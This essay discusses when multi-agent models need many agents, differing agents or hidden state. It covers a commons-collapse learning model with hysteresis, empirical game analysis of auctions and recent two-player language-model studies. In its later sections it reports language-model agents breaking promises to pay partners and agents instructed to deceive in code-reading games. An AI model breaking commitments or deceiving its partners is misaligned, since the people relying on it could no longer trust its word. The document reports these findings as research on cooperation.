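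Small models also allow proofs, and some of these apply to larger groups. If a two-player game is hard to solve, adding a third player who has nothing at stake and whose choices affect nobody gives a three-player game that is just as hard. Hardness results for two agents therefore limit any method meant to work for every group size. Efficient algorithms don't carry over in the same way. Littman and Stone's method efficiently finds equilibria of repeated two-player games, but Borgs and colleagues showed that the problem becomes hard with three players.

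However, a problem that affects two agents doesn't necessarily affect every larger group. The two farmers who lost a quarter of the gains from trading water at a fixed price would lose only about 5% of them in a market of two hundred farmers.

### A commons that can collapse

Barfuss and colleagues argue for studying large collectives, but they illustrate their approach with a model of two agents and two environmental states. In the prosperous state, each agent decides whether to contribute 5 to a public good. The total grows by a factor of 1.2, and the agents share it equally. Each agent that defects by not contributing adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses.

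| Choices in the prosperous state | Payoff if there is no collapse | Chance of collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 1 each | 0 |
| One defects | cooperator −2, defector 3 | 10% |
| Both defect | 0 each | 20% |

After a collapse, both agents get −5 per round until the environment recovers. The chance of recovery is 1% per round, so a collapse lasts about 100 rounds on average.

The agents choose actions based only on the current state (described in *Framework* in the model's documentation), so they cannot retaliate as tit-for-tat does. Two agents with this limitation could not sustain cooperation in the farmers' original game, because one worker was enough to keep the channel clear. In this model, by contrast, every defection puts the shared environment at risk.

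Whether that risk deters an agent depends on how much it values the future. If its partner always cooperates, an agent that defects once gains 2 if nothing goes wrong. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent would lose about 14 in a collapse, so a 10% chance of collapse means an expected loss of about 1.4, which is less than the gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would lose about 58, and the expected loss of about 5.8 is greater than the gain.

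The agents don't calculate this in advance. They learn by a rule that adjusts the probability of each action:

Xₜ₊₁(s, a) = Xₜ(s, a) · exp(α · δₜ(s, a)) / Z.

Xₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at learning step t. The prediction error δₜ(s, a) is how much better the action turns out than the agent expected, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

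Suppose an agent cooperates half the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. If cooperating earns 1 point more than expected and defecting earns 1 point less, its probability of cooperating rises from 50% to 55%.

An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates the prediction error from random experience. Barfuss and colleagues instead average the error over everything the agents and the environment might do next. A pair of agents therefore follows the same path every time it starts from the same policies, and tracing thousands of such paths takes little compute.

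### How the outcome comes to depend on history

Barfuss and colleagues started the agents from 250 random pairs of policies at each discount factor and followed them until they stopped changing.

| Discount factor | Where the agents end up |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 0.7 | Both defect, wherever they start |
| Between about 0.7 and 0.85 | Both cooperate or both defect, depending on where they start |
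| Above about 0.85 | Both cooperate, wherever they start |

In the middle range, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-sustaining. An agent with a cooperative partner can eliminate the risk of collapse by cooperating too. An agent whose partner defects would give up 2 units of payoff to cooperate and still face a 10% chance of collapse in every round. The future it protects would also be worth less, because its partner contributes nothing to the public good.

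Near the boundary between cooperation and defection, a tiny difference in how cooperative one agent is at the start determines which outcome both reach. In one pair of runs, the agents' policies seemed to settle after about 180 learning steps and barely moved for another 200. The agents then cooperated in one run and defected in the other. Learning also took about ten times as long at discount factors near 0.75 as at high discount factors.

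The experimenters then changed the discount factor gradually while the agents kept learning. Starting from defection, the agents switched to cooperation when the discount factor reached about 0.83. When it fell again, they kept cooperating until it reached about 0.7. At 0.8, two identical pairs of agents in identical environments can therefore behave in opposite ways because one pair previously had a higher discount factor. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. In practice, once cooperation breaks down, restoring the conditions that previously sustained it may not bring it back.

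A researcher could easily miss all of this in a large simulation. Someone who stopped after 300 steps would have recorded the plateau as the final result. As the discount factor rises, more of the 250 starting points lead to full cooperation, so the average level of cooperation rises smoothly. That average could be mistaken for a sign that agents are gradually becoming more cooperative. And if only 5% of starting points lead to cooperation, a researcher who does ten runs has a 60% chance of never seeing it.

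Large simulations often limit researchers to a few runs. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a small language model on a simple two-player card game typically took 100 hours on a workstation with two graphics processors. Repeating that training from 250 starting points at each of 20 discount factors would take the same workstation 57 years.

The simplifications have drawbacks, however. Barfuss and colleagues cite a comparison in which the random fluctuations of ordinary learning greatly helped agents learn to cooperate, and the averaged equation removes those fluctuations. They consider it highly likely that large learning systems also show abrupt transitions and hysteresis, but they list when this happens as an open question. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.85 belong to these particular payoffs and probabilities, so we can infer little from them about any real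 commons.

A small model can also be a starting point for a larger one. The environment comes from *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* by Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), who treated the number of actors as a variable and worked out how severe a collapse must be to change the type of dilemma the actors face. For large groups, this critical severity approaches a fixed amount per actor, regardless of how much the public good multiplies contributions. They could study large groups this way because the actors were alike and the environment had only two states.

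### Reducing a large simulation to a small game

Researchers can also build a detailed simulation first and extract a small game from it. This is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, describe as a repeated process:

1. Choose a few strategies for the agents. They can be simple rules or trained neural networks.
2. Simulate combinations of these strategies many times and record the average payoffs.
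3. Treat the averages as the payoff table of an ordinary game and look for its equilibria.
4. Look for new strategies that do well against the equilibrium, add them to the game and repeat.

In their worked example, three bidders compete in a series of three auctions. Each bidder knows what the goods are worth to it but not what they are worth to the others, and learns a little from each result. A complete strategy would specify a bid for every possible valuation and history. Wellman and colleagues consider just three strategies, which bid 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next good would add to the value of the bidder's winnings. They simulated each distinct combination 10,000 times. This table gives the average payoff to one bidder:

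| The other two bid | Bid 30% | Bid 50% | Bid 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 30% | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 30% and 50% | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 30% and 70% | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 50% | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 70% | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 70% and 70% | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If all three bid 30%, each gets 51.5 and would get less by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one in which nobody randomizes.

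With five bidders, the low bids are no longer an equilibrium, although the strategies are the same. When everyone bids 30%, each gets 37.6, but one who switches to 50% gets 39.2. Advice based on a study of three bidders would have been wrong for five, and a few extra simulations were enough to find this out.

The method can handle large groups if the agents are interchangeable. A hundred such bidders choosing among three strategies have 5,151 distinct combinations. Checking whether it is an equilibrium for everyone to bid 30% requires simulating only three: the one where everyone bids 30% and the two where a single bidder switches to another strategy, though finding an equilibrium usually takes more simulations.

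The choice of strategies determines what the reduction loses. A researcher who reduces the repeated prisoner's dilemma to "always cooperate" and "always defect" will miss the cooperation that tit-for-tat can sustain. An equilibrium of the reduced game also may not hold once agents can use strategies outside the table. In the auction example with three bidders, adding a 40% bid as a fourth strategy would not break the equilibrium, since it earns 50.5 against two bidders at 30%, but adding a 20% bid might.

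The table records only the total payoff from a whole course of play, so it also does not show when the agents could respond to one another or whether the environment was close to collapse. Barfuss and colleagues suggest reducing a large environment to a few important states instead of a single table. That would preserve the difference between a prosperous and a degraded commons, which produces the hysteresis in their model.

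Finally, the payoffs are estimates. When the other two bidders bid 50%, bidding 30% earns 36.9 and bidding 50% earns 36.8, a difference small enough that sampling error could reverse it. The simulator is also a model, and running it more times cannot correct a mistake in how it represents the auction.

### Recent work that still uses two players

The agenda documents call for research on large populations, and some researchers have started this work in experiments with groups of language models. Other recent studies of cooperation and strategic reasoning still use two players.

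In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can use contracts to hold each other to their promises. Two copies of a model cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the square's colour with each move. Red and blue squares are equally common, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. On some boards each player needs the other's chips to reach the goal, and on others only one does. The players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

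On average, the six models broke 32% of their promises to pay, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. In one version, the players first negotiated a contract. Another language model turned it into a structured list of payments, which the game enforced. With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

A contract left in ordinary language could be worse than no contract. On boards where each player depended on the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the structured contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with an ordinary-language contract were more likely to use it as a reason to refuse trades they still needed.

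This is a good use of a two-player model, because two players are enough to make promises tempting to break, and the experimenters changed only the form of the contract. But most models played each board just once per type of contract. Wyse and colleagues also acknowledge that they used a simplified game, paired each model only with a copy of itself, and did not repeat the interaction, so trust and reputation could not develop. They note that more than two players would let them study collusion and coalitions. In a larger group, some farmers could also benefit from a contract without signing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which called in June 2026 for research on millions of agents, helped fund the study.

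He and colleagues trained a language model to reason about its opponent in a "two-player alternating Markov game", in which the players take turns. Before each move, the model wrote down its guesses about what the opponent had intended and which move the opponent expected, along with its own intention and a prediction of the opponent's response. During training, a judge compared three of these statements with the opponent's actual reasoning and actions, and the model received credit for accuracy. Its score in a small version of Hanabi rose from 58 to 80 out of 100. Without that credit, it did no better than existing methods.

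He and colleagues say that their method extends to more agents but leave the engineering to future work. The extension may take much more computation. Two players have two relationships to assess, one in each direction, while ten players have 90, not counting what one opponent believes about another. The training also requires access to the opponent's private reasoning, which a rival developer is unlikely to provide.

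These studies may still relax the other restrictions of the usual Markov game:

| Study | Players in a game | How the players differ | What is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyse and colleagues | 2 | Chips, and on some boards bargaining position | Mainly the partner's intentions |
| He and colleagues | 2 | Order of play | Cards, in two of the three training games |
| *When Numbers Start Talking* | 2 | Cooperative or selfish personality | The partner's personality |
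| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | 2, followed by a population | Instructions to cooperate, deceive or just maximize payoff | Little, because players read each other's code |

In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), agents with fixed personalities played pairwise games without knowing their partner's personality. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that could read the opponent's program before choosing a move. They first studied pairs, where agents told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents, and then simulated how different kinds of agent would spread through a population. This progression suggests that two-player studies can lead to work on populations as well as compete with it.

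### Has anyone measured the shift?

A search found no survey that counts the agents in each study. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a systematic review, concentrates on mechanisms of cooperation and their strengths and weaknesses. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues counted keywords to compare research on conflict with research on cooperation, which is a separate question. The best evidence of a shift is therefore a set of agendas, a funding call and a growing list of examples, which show that interest has moved but not what share of research has.

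The examples don't give a clear starting date either. According to Wellman and colleagues, researchers at IBM were simulating markets with up to twenty agents in 2002. Barfuss and colleagues cite a 2018 platform for reinforcement learning with many agents. Research on large groups has existed alongside research on pairs for decades, so a recent increase in one may not have changed the balance between them much.

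Flint and colleagues simulated populations of about 10,000 agents that met two at a time, so their study could count as research on 10,000 agents or on two. A survey of the field should therefore record how many agents interact at once, how many distinct policies they have, and what each can see. If it sampled papers from the same conferences each year, it could also show whether two-player work is shrinking or just becoming a smaller part of a growing field.

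### Choosing a model

A model needs many agents, different agents or hidden state only if leaving that feature out could change the answer. One small counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that some method always works. Zinkevich and colleagues needed only two players and two states to show that action values do not always determine the right policy. A model used to make predictions about a particular irrigation channel, however, has to include whatever would change the farmers' behaviour there.

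The number of agents could matter if each agent's contribution counts for less in a larger group, if agents cannot punish a defector without hurting others, if some agents could form a coalition, or if accidents add up. If a hundred farmers meet only in pairs and carry no reputation from one meeting to the next, a two-agent model may be enough to describe each meeting, although the population as a whole may still develop conventions.

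Differences between agents could change a study's conclusions if the task rewards specialists or has several incompatible solutions. They also matter if the agents will meet partners trained elsewhere. Experiments with copies of one agent are adequate for a fleet that one company trains and controls, but they can badly overstate how well agents will cooperate with partners they didn't train with.

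A modeller can judge whether hidden state matters by asking what an agent would do differently if it knew what another agent knows. For example, sharing signals helped the two rescuers little when splitting up did them little harm, so a model in which both see everything would have been nearly right. The modeller needs to apply the same test to hidden goals.

| Question about the farmers | What could change the answer | A suitable first model |
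| --- | --- | --- |
| Can fear of a silted channel replace retaliation? | How much each farmer's shirking adds to the risk | Two farmers, two states |
| Will a shared channel survive free-riding? | Number | A public-goods game at several group sizes |
| Can a newcomer work with an established team? | Differences in habits | Pairings of separately trained agents |
| Should farmers publish their gauge readings? | Hidden state | Two farmers with private readings |
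| Can a group expose farmers who secretly work together against it? | Number and hidden loyalties together | A hidden-role game with at least five players |
| Which trading rules will hold up in a market of rival agents? | All three | A detailed simulation, reduced to a game among a few strategies |

The features can interact, as they do in the hidden-role game, so a modeller who tests them only one at a time may miss a problem. But adding them all at once makes the result hard to explain and check. A reasonable compromise is to solve the small version, add the feature most likely to matter, and then test pairs of features that seem likely to reinforce each other. If the answer stays the same, the small model was probably adequate for that question. If it changes, as it did when the auction grew from three bidders to five, the comparison shows which feature the model has to include.
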